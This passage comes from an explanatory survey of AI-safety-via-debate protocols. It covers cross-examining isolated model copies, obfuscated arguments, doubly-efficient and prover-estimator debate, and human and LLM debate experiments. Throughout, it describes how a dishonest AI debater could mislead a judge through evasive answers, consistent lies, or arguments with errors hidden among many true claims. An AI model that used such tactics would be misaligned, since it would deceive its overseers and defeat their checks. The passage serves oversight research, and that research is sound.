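In the ice cube debate, the copy answered that "displaces more water" meant the ice alone, and the critic then challenged the inference that the water level would rise. The copy could instead have answered that the phrase meant the ice and its air together. Their combined displacement stays the same when the bubble opens, so the critic would have challenged the claim that displacement increases.

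The copy could also have refused to choose. The critic would then rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the refusal to the judge. Barnes and colleagues say only that they hope this works, and they suspect that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency could still defeat the mechanism. There is some reason for their hope, because a proposer that won't say what "displaces more water" means can't easily use the phrase to explain why the level rises.

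#### The four premises

The case for cross-examination depends on four premises: copies can't coordinate, honest answers agree, evasive answers conflict, and the judge recognises a conflict.

Copies of the debater can't coordinate if each one is cut off from everything that happened after the claim, but the critic's question can still give them information. If the critic asks "Do you mean the ice alone, which wouldn't raise the level?", the copy can guess what the critic plans to challenge and adjust its answer. The critic therefore needs to word its question the same way whichever claim it means to challenge.

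An honest debater's answers agree if it had one meaning in mind when it wrote the claim. But it may not have, because someone can write "the iceberg" in good faith without considering whether the air counts. An honest debater that expects questions has a reason to settle such details before making the claim.

Evasive answers conflict because no single meaning makes the whole argument work. The proposer needs "the ice alone" when the critic attacks the claim about displacement and "the ice and the air" when the critic attacks the inference. A copy of the proposer that doesn't know which attack is coming has to guess which meaning to give. If ten copies each choose between the two meanings at random, they will all agree in only about one in 500 debates.

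A judge needs no physics to see that "the ice alone" and "the ice and the air" are different answers. The team also told its judges to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so compelling evidence of a lie settles the debate. This makes the judge's task easier, but an honest debater can lose if the judge mistakenly finds a contradiction.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, isolated copies extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that NEXP is larger than PSPACE.

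A small exam timetable shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a school has to fit exams in maths, physics and chemistry into Monday and Tuesday, and every pair of subjects has a student who takes both. Two of the three exams must fall on the same day, so every timetable has a clash, but the proposer claims to have a timetable without one. The judge has time to hear about only two exams. The proposer says Monday for whichever exam the critic asks about first and Tuesday for the second. The judge hears no clash because the proposer can fit its second answer to its first.

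Now suppose separate copies answer the two questions, and neither knows what the other was asked. If the copies follow a fixed timetable, the critic asks about the two exams that clash. If they make up their answers, the critic asks several copies about the same exam until two of them name different days.

In the notation used for PSPACE, the proposer in the ordinary debate only has to make this statement true:

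$$\forall i\, \exists s\, \forall j\, \exists t: \text{ exams } i \text{ and } j \text{ can take place on days } s \text{ and } t$$

The proposer chooses the day *t* after hearing about exam *i* and choosing *s*. With isolated copies, it needs a complete timetable *T* that exists before any question:

$$\exists T\, \forall i\, \forall j: \text{ exams } i \text{ and } j \text{ can take place on days } T(i) \text{ and } T(j)$$

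For the three exams, the first statement is true and the second is false. Here the judge could read the whole timetable. If a short rule described 2¹⁰⁰ exams and their clashes, the timetable would be too long to write out, but two answers would still be enough to expose a clash. It is a textbook result that a judge who tosses coins and questions two all-powerful provers in separate rooms can decide exactly the questions in NEXP.

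Barnes and colleagues' own argument uses a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and has intermediate states too long for the judge to read. The critic wants to narrow the dispute to one half of the computation. But if the proposer describes the middle state vaguely, exponentially many precise states may fit the description, and the critic then can't tell which half contains the error.

Copies solve this if they give one answer more than half the time when asked for a particular bit of a particular state. Barnes and colleagues assume that the critic, as a copy of the same model, can identify that answer without asking. It can therefore narrow the dispute as if the proposer had written out every state. If the bits the proposer reports at the last step match its copies' usual answers, the step is visibly wrong. If it reports different bits, the critic questions copies from the start of the debate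 until one contradicts the proposer.

The critic loses nothing by waiting until that last step to ask questions, but only because it can predict the answers. Otherwise, it would have to ask before deciding which half to challenge. In either case, the protocol must keep the copies available to the end, or the proposer could safely change its story at the last step.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a survey of several safety proposals, treats theorems like this one as lower bounds that depend on optimal play. One commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues found the linked proof hard to follow and asked for a statement in standard terms.

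A more serious limitation is that the argument gives the debaters unlimited computing power. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA. This class resembles NP, except that the judge may toss coins while checking a short proof. We can therefore infer little from the extension to NEXP about what real models could establish. Making a proposer say what it means still has a practical benefit that doesn't depend on that extension.

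### Stray answers and consistent lies

An honest debater can contradict itself by accident. If each copy of the honest debater gives an inconsistent answer 5% of the time, a critic who asks ten times will get at least one such answer in about 40% of debates (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Under the 2019 rules, the critic can show the judge that answer and hide the other nine.

Showing the judge a count of all ten answers would remove most of this advantage. At the same 5% rate, at least half the answers would be stray in fewer than one debate in 10,000. A dishonest debater couldn't exploit the tolerance for slips either. If it gives one meaning 95% of the time, the critic can plan its challenge around that meaning, and if it divides its answers evenly, the judge can see the split. This would change the 2019 rules, and it works only if slips are independent. If most honest copies misread a question in the same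 way, the error would look like a considered answer.

Narrower questions should reduce the variation itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a version in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the current debate, asks the opponent to commit to whether a proposition is true or false, and brings the answer back to the main debate. Restricting the answer to true or false avoids disputes over whether "dog" and "canine" count as different answers, an example from the comments on the post by Barnes and colleagues.

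Another problem raised there is that copies could agree simply by always saying yes. One commenter suggests asking some copies whether the statement is true and others whether it is false. A critic could also ask a question so obscure that honest copies answer it differently. Judges would have to disregard such a contradiction unless the debater's argument depends on the answer.

A dishonest debater can avoid contradicting itself by settling on one meaning in advance. Cross-examination is supposed to push it to do this, because the flaw in its argument then stays in one place, but the questions don't expose the flaw. If every copy of the proposer answers "the ice alone", the judge sees no inconsistency, and the critic still has to show that the water level doesn't rise. A protocol with cross-examination but no way to challenge the flawed claim would not catch a dishonest debater that stays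 consistent. Even with both steps, an obfuscated argument could still defeat the critic.

Another objection is that each debater may not know what the other knows. Two copies of a model, given opposite sides to defend, could each spend all their effort on their own side. In reply, a commenter suggested that the debaters share activations (the model's internal state as it processes the debate) as well as weights (its learned parameters), so that one model is in effect consulted twice. The commenter was unsure of the details.

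Barnes and colleagues also worry that training might never settle down, because they think the debate game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies where neither side could do better by changing its own. A lying debater needs its copies to tell the same story without its opponent predicting it, but the opponent is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. Teammates who pick at random will often fail to match, and if they follow a fixed rule, the other team can work it out.

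### What experiments have tested

The 2019 team couldn't make copies of people, so it devised substitutes. In one, if an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the relevant round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith, because a debater who was losing could keep going back.

A second design used teams of two. A debater could accuse its opponent of changing an answer to suit the debate. The opponent's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the original claim, then answered the same question. If the accuser's partner correctly guessed which answer came from the teammate, the accuser's side won the debate. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess succeeds half the time, so a debater with less than an even chance of winning has a reason to make an accusation. In the version Barnes and Christiano describe, the teammate answers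 the questions and nobody has to guess. This rewards debaters for leaving clear notes about what they mean.

Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but they give no accuracy figures and don't say whether debates reached the 90% target. The team was also changing several rules at once to fix problems as they appeared, so we can't tell from its impression how much the questions contributed. Debaters were still unsure what some of the physics problems assumed, so Barnes and Christiano later added a "question-definer", a person who explained what the problem meant without seeing the debate.

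An earlier copy of a language model is easy to restore and question, since the model only needs the transcript up to the claim, followed by the question. But a short search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no experiment that measured how questioning isolated copies affects a judge's verdicts, though a longer search might find one.

The closest test found is *Auto-Arena* (2024), in which two language models debate a question, criticise each other's answers and ask follow-up questions. Each model has access to the earlier exchange when it answers, so it can adapt its answers to what has already been said. The debates are also used to rank the models rather than to help a judge find the right answer. The research group Arcadia Alignment compared several debate protocols in 2026, testing critiques and rebuttals but not questions between debaters.

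*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, proposes borrowing cross-examination from American policy debate, where an opponent questions each speaker for three minutes after an opening speech. It reports no experiment. David Africa, who has run some debate experiments, warned in a reply that extra roles and rules could make a protocol harder to analyse and weaken the benefit of self-play, in which a model trains by debating itself. Policy debate also lacks the isolation that Barnes and colleagues' argument depends on, because the speaker who answers has heard everything said so far and can choose whichever meaning is safest at that point.

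## When an unchallenged claim can be accepted

Most claims in a debate are never questioned or challenged. In the ice cube debate, the critic attacked only the last inference, and the judge accepted without question that the air escapes as the ice melts. Debate saves the judge work only if the judge can accept claims in this way, so it is important to know when doing so is safe.

### What the critic's silence shows

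A judge who accepts an unchallenged claim treats the critic's silence as evidence that the claim is true. This is reasonable if the critic was trying to win, could have found an error if there was one, and could have shown that error to the judge, because it would then have challenged a false claim. The protocol must also have allowed the challenge, since otherwise the critic would have been silent even if it had found an error.

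Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives the claim beforehand, and *c* the chance that the critic would have exposed the claim if it were false. If the critic leaves true claims alone, then after its silence the probability that the claim is true is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

Suppose *p* is 50%, and the critic is certain to try to win, finds 90% of errors and can demonstrate 90% of those it finds. Then *c* is 0.81, and the critic's silence raises the probability that the claim is correct to 84%. If the critic can't find any errors of this kind, *c* is 0 and the probability stays at 50%.

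The value of *c* has to hold for the false claims a proposer would choose to make. A critic that exposes 81% of ordinary mistakes may expose a much smaller share of the false claims that a proposer has learned to make because critics miss them.

#### The 2019 instruction to judges

Barnes and colleagues wrote this inference into their 2019 rules. If a debate ended early because no contested objections remained, judges had to assume that they would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued it out. They also had to assume that no other claim had an obvious objection that they would probably have accepted.

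The team was "pretty sure" that judges shouldn't update in exactly this way. What a judge can infer from a concession depends on why debaters concede, which in turn depends on how judges treat concessions. Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning, and its opponent raises a bogus objection that the judge would accept 15% of the time if it were debated. If the honest debater contests the objection, that dispute may decide the whole debate, and its chance of winning falls to 85%. If conceding leaves it with an 88% chance, it should concede. A judge following the instruction then treats the objection as probably valid, although it would have rejected the objection 85% of the time after a debate. Once debaters learn that the judge does this, they expect conceding to hurt their chances more, and the honest debater may start contesting such objections.

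A debater could also have left a claim unchallenged for lack of space. All of a debater's objections in a round had to fit into 250 characters, so a debater facing four doubtful claims might have had room to attack only two.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

A critic who wants to win and has plenty of room to object may still not know where the error is. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often exploit this with obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can feasibly find it.

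#### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe from formal logic for defending a false conclusion F. The proposer picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems about 50% likely, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and the proposer doesn't need to know which.

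A slightly more elaborate split works on each of these claims and again leaves exactly one false claim in total. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 claims, of which 1,023 are true.

In a debate that narrows turn by turn, the critic has to guess in each round which half contains the false claim. It guesses right all ten times in one debate out of 1,024. In the other 1,023, the judge checks a true claim and rules for the proposer. In the formula above, *c* is 1/1,024, so when the critic fails to expose an error, the probability of F rises only from 50% to 50.02%. A 99% chance of reaching the false claim would take 4,714 such debates, and reading all 1,024 claims would be quicker.

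If the critic says only that there must be an error somewhere, the judge can't tell whether the argument is flawed, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, a proposer who says that every step is very probably right, and a critic who says that some step is probably wrong. A judge that sides with proposers in such cases will accept obfuscated arguments, and one that sides with critics will reject long honest arguments.

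#### Where such arguments arise

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unpublished primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't show that 91 is 7 × 13. A dishonest debater can claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably tell where the factors lie, it could factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

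Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to produce one is weak evidence that none exists, whereas a mistake in the proof of a primality test would be much easier to find. The judge would then know to give more weight to a failure to find a mistake in the proof than to a failure to produce a factor.

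They were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and they saw no feature that would let a judge tell it from an honest one. Honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side.

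Barnes had also met the problem by accident while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She was sure that without friction they squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to imply that one pipe would squirt further, and she couldn't find the flaw in that argument.

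A debate about counting primes can fail in the same way. The critic in the earlier example always knew which half of the range had a false total. Suppose instead that it can only estimate the totals for large ranges, and that the proposer has overstated the count by eight, spreading the excess evenly. Each time the critic guesses a half, that half contains only about half of the remaining excess. After three rounds, the count is overstated by about one, and in a 40-round debate the critic will almost certainly pick a half with a correct total before the range is small enough to count exactly.

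Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for such a search to find a single flaw, or robust, meaning it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing out the argument so that the critic can search it

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps arguments small enough for the critic to check in full. For each step that depends on human judgement, the proposer states the probability that a person would answer yes, and a random draw turns this into a yes or a no. The critic can abort at any step if it thinks the stated probability is too far off, and the judge then compares that probability with human opinions on that step alone. If the critic never aborts, the judge adopts the final answer.

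This last rule accepts a claim solely because the critic has not objected to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend it for use after training, when people would trust the proposer's output without any human check as long as the critic points out no flaw.

The critic can find any serious error by redoing every written step, and its right to abort must cover every one of those steps. If the rules exempted step 700 of 1,024, the proposer could make its one false statement there and do the other steps correctly, and the critic would have nothing else to object to.

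If small errors in the stated probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer, an honest proposer gets a yes verdict at least 60% of the time when the correct answer is yes, whatever the critic does. When the correct answer is no, a dishonest proposer gets a yes at most 40% of the time against an honest critic. At these rates, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

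The number of opinions the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it may still be very large. Even if an error in the stated probabilities shifts the probability of the final answer by no more than its own size, the judge must compare the proposer's figure with public opinion to within 1/600 under the constants in the published protocol, and it collects about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. A tighter proof might reduce this number. If human judgement on each question is fixed, one answer is enough.

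The more basic limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. This requirement stops the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example, who would have to record checking more candidate factors than anyone could list. But it also excludes true conclusions whose full justification is too long to write out. An AI system that writes software, for instance, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection before the critic raises it. Barnes and Christiano add that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check to the same standard.

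### Letting the critic state how unsure it is

A critic facing 1,024 claims with one hidden error does know something useful, which is that each claim has about a one in 1,000 chance of being false. An ordinary debate gives it no way to use this. In the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the critic, there called the estimator, only has to state probabilities, and the proposer has to show that they are wrong:

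1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The proposer bets that this probability is too low or too high, or declines to bet.
3. The proposer splits the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false among them.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities, works out which answer it implies, and settles the bet with that answer.
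5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. In the last round, the judge settles the bet by checking the claim directly.

A bet wins or loses an amount equal to the distance between the estimator's probability and the outcome, so both the size and direction of the estimator's error matter. The proposer also gets a starting reward, which is larger the more closely the estimator's first probability agrees with the proposer's answer.

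Take a question that depends on four subclaims, all of which must be true, and suppose that exactly one is false but neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the proposer picks one and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth:

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.25 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.75 = 0$$

The proposer also gains nothing on average by betting that 75% is too high. But suppose all four subclaims are true and the proposer knows this. If the estimator still gives each 75%, the proposer gains 0.25 whichever it picks. The proposer can gain from the estimator's doubts only if it knows more than the estimator does.

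When neither side can find the error, the argument stands in an ordinary debate because the critic can't refute it, but under this protocol the estimator's doubt stands because the proposer can't show that it is misplaced.

#### Doubt in bad faith

An estimator could also defeat a sound argument by spreading doubt across its subclaims. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 subclaims are all true, and they are. The estimator says that exactly one is false and gives each a 1% chance of being that one. This denies the conclusion, but the estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so an honest proposer can gain only 0.01 by betting on any one of them.

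The protocol therefore guarantees success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If the conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true, ρ is 100. If it needs only a majority of them to be true, and that majority holds by a wide margin, ρ is small. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that an honest proposer who finally exposes the estimator's error wins back more than it lost in earlier rounds.

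An honest proposer also has to know the answers to the subclaims it puts forward. If it can't build a stable argument from such subclaims, it loses even if its conclusion is true. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it accept false conclusions, because the guarantee against a dishonest proposer doesn't depend on stability. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of the problem, since one bad step can invalidate a whole proof. The paper suggests checking mathematical subclaims with proof software such as Lean and using debate for the fuzzier ones.

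The proof that a suitable estimator exists builds it through repeated corrections. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure on questions whose answers are unknown. The proof shows that an estimator of limited size exists, but training might not find it. The bound on its size contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the proposer has to split each claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

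The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol handles the same stable arguments but requires less of the critic, who never needs to know which of the proposer's answers are false. As in the earlier example of the published papers, the critic either objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers or picks a subclaim at random. Anyone can verify the objection by calculation, and the weights for the random pick depend only on the structure of the argument. The debate continues with the chosen subclaim until the judge checks the last one.

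#### The 99 papers in full

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. The claim is false, but the proposer lists 66 papers as supporting it. At most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false, and an entry picked at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of being false.

The judge may be unable to assess even a single paper. Suppose that the verdict on each paper depends in the same way on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 claims that the judge can check. There are then 99³, or 970,299, claims at the lowest level. The critic makes three random picks, one at each level. If the proposer is lying, each pick has at least a one in four chance of leading from one lie to another, so the critic exposes the proposer with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1/64.

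A single run therefore proves very little. If the proposer survives one, the probability that its claim is true rises from 50% to at least 50.4%, which is hardly a reason to accept it. The debaters have to repeat the debate *n* times, where *n* is large enough that a liar survives all the runs at most 1% of the time:

$$\left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^n \le 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 292.4$$

After 293 runs without a loss, the probability is at least 99%. The judge has then made 293 checks instead of 970,299.

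If the judge's checks are accurate, an honest proposer never loses a run, so a single loss shows that the proposer is dishonest. This rule fails if the judge makes random errors. If the judge gets 1% of its checks wrong, an honest proposer has only about a 5% chance of completing 293 runs without a loss. The judge would then have to compare loss rates, which are about 1% for an honest proposer and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these rates apart reliably takes well over a thousand runs.

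#### How the protocol measures sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they were all reversed together. In the example, any 17 of the 66 supporting papers form one. Each sensitive block gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights of all the blocks containing any given answer can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under this rule.

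If all the blocks of 17 papers get equal weight, each paper belongs to 17/66 of them, so their total weight can be at most 66/17, or about 3.88. This is the inverse of the critic's chance of hitting a false entry. For any rule for combining answers, if the critic picks with the best weights, its guaranteed chance of hitting a lie is 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity.

With 99 papers and a limit of 4, the objection works out like this:

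| Papers said to support the claim | False entries if the claim is false | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 50 | Proposer loses |
| 60 | at least 11 | 5.5 | Proposer loses |
| 66 | at least 17 | 3.9 | Debate continues |
| 80 | at least 31 | 2.6 | Debate continues |
| 99 | at least 50 | 2.0 | Debate continues |

The limit of 4 allows 66 papers but not 65. If the proposer says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, the critic can object, and the proposer loses at once. Without the objection, the critic would have only a 1 in 50 chance at each level, and a 99% chance of detection across three levels would require about 576,000 runs.

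It also loses if 50 papers really support the claim, or if 60 do. An honest proposer then has to find a less sensitive argument for its conclusion. Alternatively, the designer can relax the limit. A limit of 6 admits any majority of at least 59 papers but raises the number of runs from 293 to 993.

The objection alone doesn't keep out obfuscated arguments with many levels. In the argument with 1,024 claims, each split produces two claims that must both be true. The split's sensitivity is therefore 2, which is within the limit of 4, so the critic can't object to it. The protocol still catches the lie, but only through repeated runs. With ten levels and a limit of 4, the guaranteed chance of catching it in each run is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million, so a designer relying on that guarantee would plan for about 4.8 million runs. Keeping the debate shallow therefore matters as much as keeping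 each split robust.

### Comparing what the three protocols guarantee

The theorem for prover-estimator debate gives an average-case guarantee. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, the proposer answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε depends on how often the assumptions hold. If ε is 1%, up to 5% of the answers may be wrong, and they could all concern the same sensitive topic. The other two protocols give worst-case guarantees, which rule out a proposer that lies only on a particular kind of question.

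The protocols also differ in what the debaters must learn. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other against every opponent, so a player can follow it without knowing what the opponent will do. Honesty is roughly a dominant strategy in doubly-efficient debate and in the protocol with the sensitivity objection. If the debaters repeat the debate enough times, the honest one nearly always wins, whatever its opponent tries.

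In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and gives its best reply. In prover-estimator debate, the proposer leads. For every dishonest proposer, some estimator can limit its reward, but different proposers may require different estimators. A proposer whose strategy changes during training could therefore profit from a new kind of lie until the estimator adapts. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a new kind of lie brings no such advantage, because the critic's random picks don't depend on the proposer's strategy.

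| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic must | check every written step | estimate probabilities well | sample subclaims by a known rule |
| The proposer must | write out the whole argument | give a stable argument whose parts it can answer | give a stable argument whose parts it can answer |
| Guarantee | each question | average over questions | each question, over many runs |
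| Equilibrium | dominant strategy | Stackelberg | dominant strategy |
| Excludes | arguments too long to write out | true but fragile arguments | true but fragile arguments |

Li and colleagues say that training for a dominant-strategy equilibrium is much more stable in practice. This is plausible, since the honest critic's best strategy doesn't change when its opponent's does, but they prove theorems and report no training runs. In the three-level example, a critic in training would also get a reward in only about one run in 64, so learning could be slow.

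### How few checks can be enough

All three protocols treat human judgement as a black box. The debaters and the judge can ask for a person's verdict on a question but can't inspect how the person reaches it. Li and colleagues prove that under this assumption no protocol for such arguments can do much better than theirs.

Suppose that one level has 99 papers, 66 of which really support the claim, and that a checker reads *m* papers before deciding. However it chooses them, there is some set of 17 supporting papers from which it has at most an *m* × 17/66 probability of reading any. If those 17 papers were flawed, the correct conclusion would be reversed, but the checker would notice only if it read one of them. To be reliable in both situations, it must read enough papers that it is likely to read at least one from any such set.

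Over *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong with a probability of at most ε needs

$$m \ge (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

verdicts. For three levels, a sensitivity of 4 and an error rate of 1%, that is at least 63, compared with 293 in the protocol. Both numbers grow in proportion to ρᵈ. The bound applies to each argument individually, so it doesn't come from a few unusually hard cases.

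The count *m* includes both the judge's questions and those the critic settles itself by predicting what a person would say. A designer can therefore shift work from the judge to the debaters. If the proposer wrote out all 970,299 claims in the example, the debaters could use doubly-efficient debate, and the judge would need to check only one claim. But the debaters would have to go through the entire argument, which is infeasible for most deep arguments.

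Classical results on interactive proofs avoid such limits by using the internal structure of the computation instead of treating it as a black box. Doing the same for human judgement would essentially require reading the code that produces it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols with a single debater. As Li and colleagues describe them, these work if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the human answers, or if the answers follow a simple algebraic formula. Such error tolerance is a special case of low sensitivity, and there is little reason to expect human answers to follow such a formula.

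The bound also assumes that the checker can learn where an argument is wrong only by asking for verdicts. A real critic that can solve the same problems as the proposer may have a good idea of where the error is. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use that ability to beat the bound.

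## Whether there must be an opponent

The theorems about debate assume a critic who is trying to win, so they can't show how much that critic improves the verdicts of a real judge. Experimenters can measure this by letting the judge hear only the proposer.

An opponent is a second party that sees the proposer's answer and gains if the judge rejects it. Another model that works on the ice cube question separately and also concludes that the level rises isn't an opponent, because it hasn't seen the proposer's argument and has no reason to look for a flaw in it. A proposer asked to criticise itself isn't an opponent either, because it loses if the judge rejects its answer. Its best move is to admit a harmless omission, such as ignoring the slight shrinking of the water as it cools. A copy of the proposer can be an opponent, though, if the designer rewards the copy when the judge rejects the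 answer.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a second consultant could replace an opponent on programming problems. The two consultants each wrote and defended a solution without seeing the other's work. With Qwen3.5-122B as the consultants and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.24). Adding a critic instead raised it by 0.14. With a weaker pair of models, the second consultant lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638, and a critic made no difference. A second consultant may do better in other settings, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it was the strongest baseline in a 2024 study that trained models to debate.

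### Human debaters and a story the judge couldn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measured what an opponent adds when skilled people argue. The debates were about hard comprehension questions on science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team.

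In a debate, each side wrote up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software verified. In consultancy, one person defended an answer that the experimenters picked at random. The limits were doubled so that the judge could get as much text per round as in a debate. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. The experimenters also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

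| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% |

With human debaters, the opponent's ten-point advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, the experimenters found no significant difference.

Consultancy failed even though human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did and revealed more of it over a whole session (5.8%, compared with 3.5% in debates). Consultants could still choose what to leave out. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a debater's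 claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it, so the debater needs fewer quotations to support it.

In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater hadn't presented important evidence from the story when it was needed. Michael and colleagues expect such omissions to become rarer as debaters improve, and concealment by consultants to become more common. The table fits that prediction, since judges were more accurate in debate, and less accurate in consultancy, when people replaced GPT-4. However, neither change was statistically significant. Part of the explanation is also that GPT-4 was a poor liar in 2023, which left an opponent little deception to expose. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended a right one.

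The experimenters began the debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, so they didn't collect the four sets of data side by side. The group of participants also changed over that time. They report checks that partly address this. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of opposition from the benefit of seeing more relevant evidence, because the opponent supplied both.

### When the judge can see the whole question

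To separate the two, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, which covered three kinds of task. In extractive tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In closed tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Multimodal tasks added images, which the judge could also see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and it was also one of the four models that served as judges.

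Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on all three kinds of task. The results were much less favourable when Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the same judge answering alone:

| Judge | Extractive: debate against judge alone | Closed: debate against judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
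| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

In the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article itself. In the multimodal tasks, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, debate and the judge alone didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11), but consultancy did worse than both. A lone advocate can therefore make a judge do worse than it would alone. In such cases, debate does better than consultancy mostly because the opponent undoes the harm a lone advocate would cause.

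Kenton and colleagues also examined 24 debates on closed tasks in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of these the judge failed because of its own logical errors. The honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge hadn't used this. In six of the other twelve, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity.

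These experiments tested people and the models of 2023 and 2024, and later studies have repeated the comparison with newer debaters and human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In the 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while the change from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy could be due to chance. The judges who saw debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve, and their final accuracy was only about nine points higher. When weaker models were the judges, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings.

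### Who chooses the side

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with assigned answers. Designers can also let one or both models choose:

| Protocol | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
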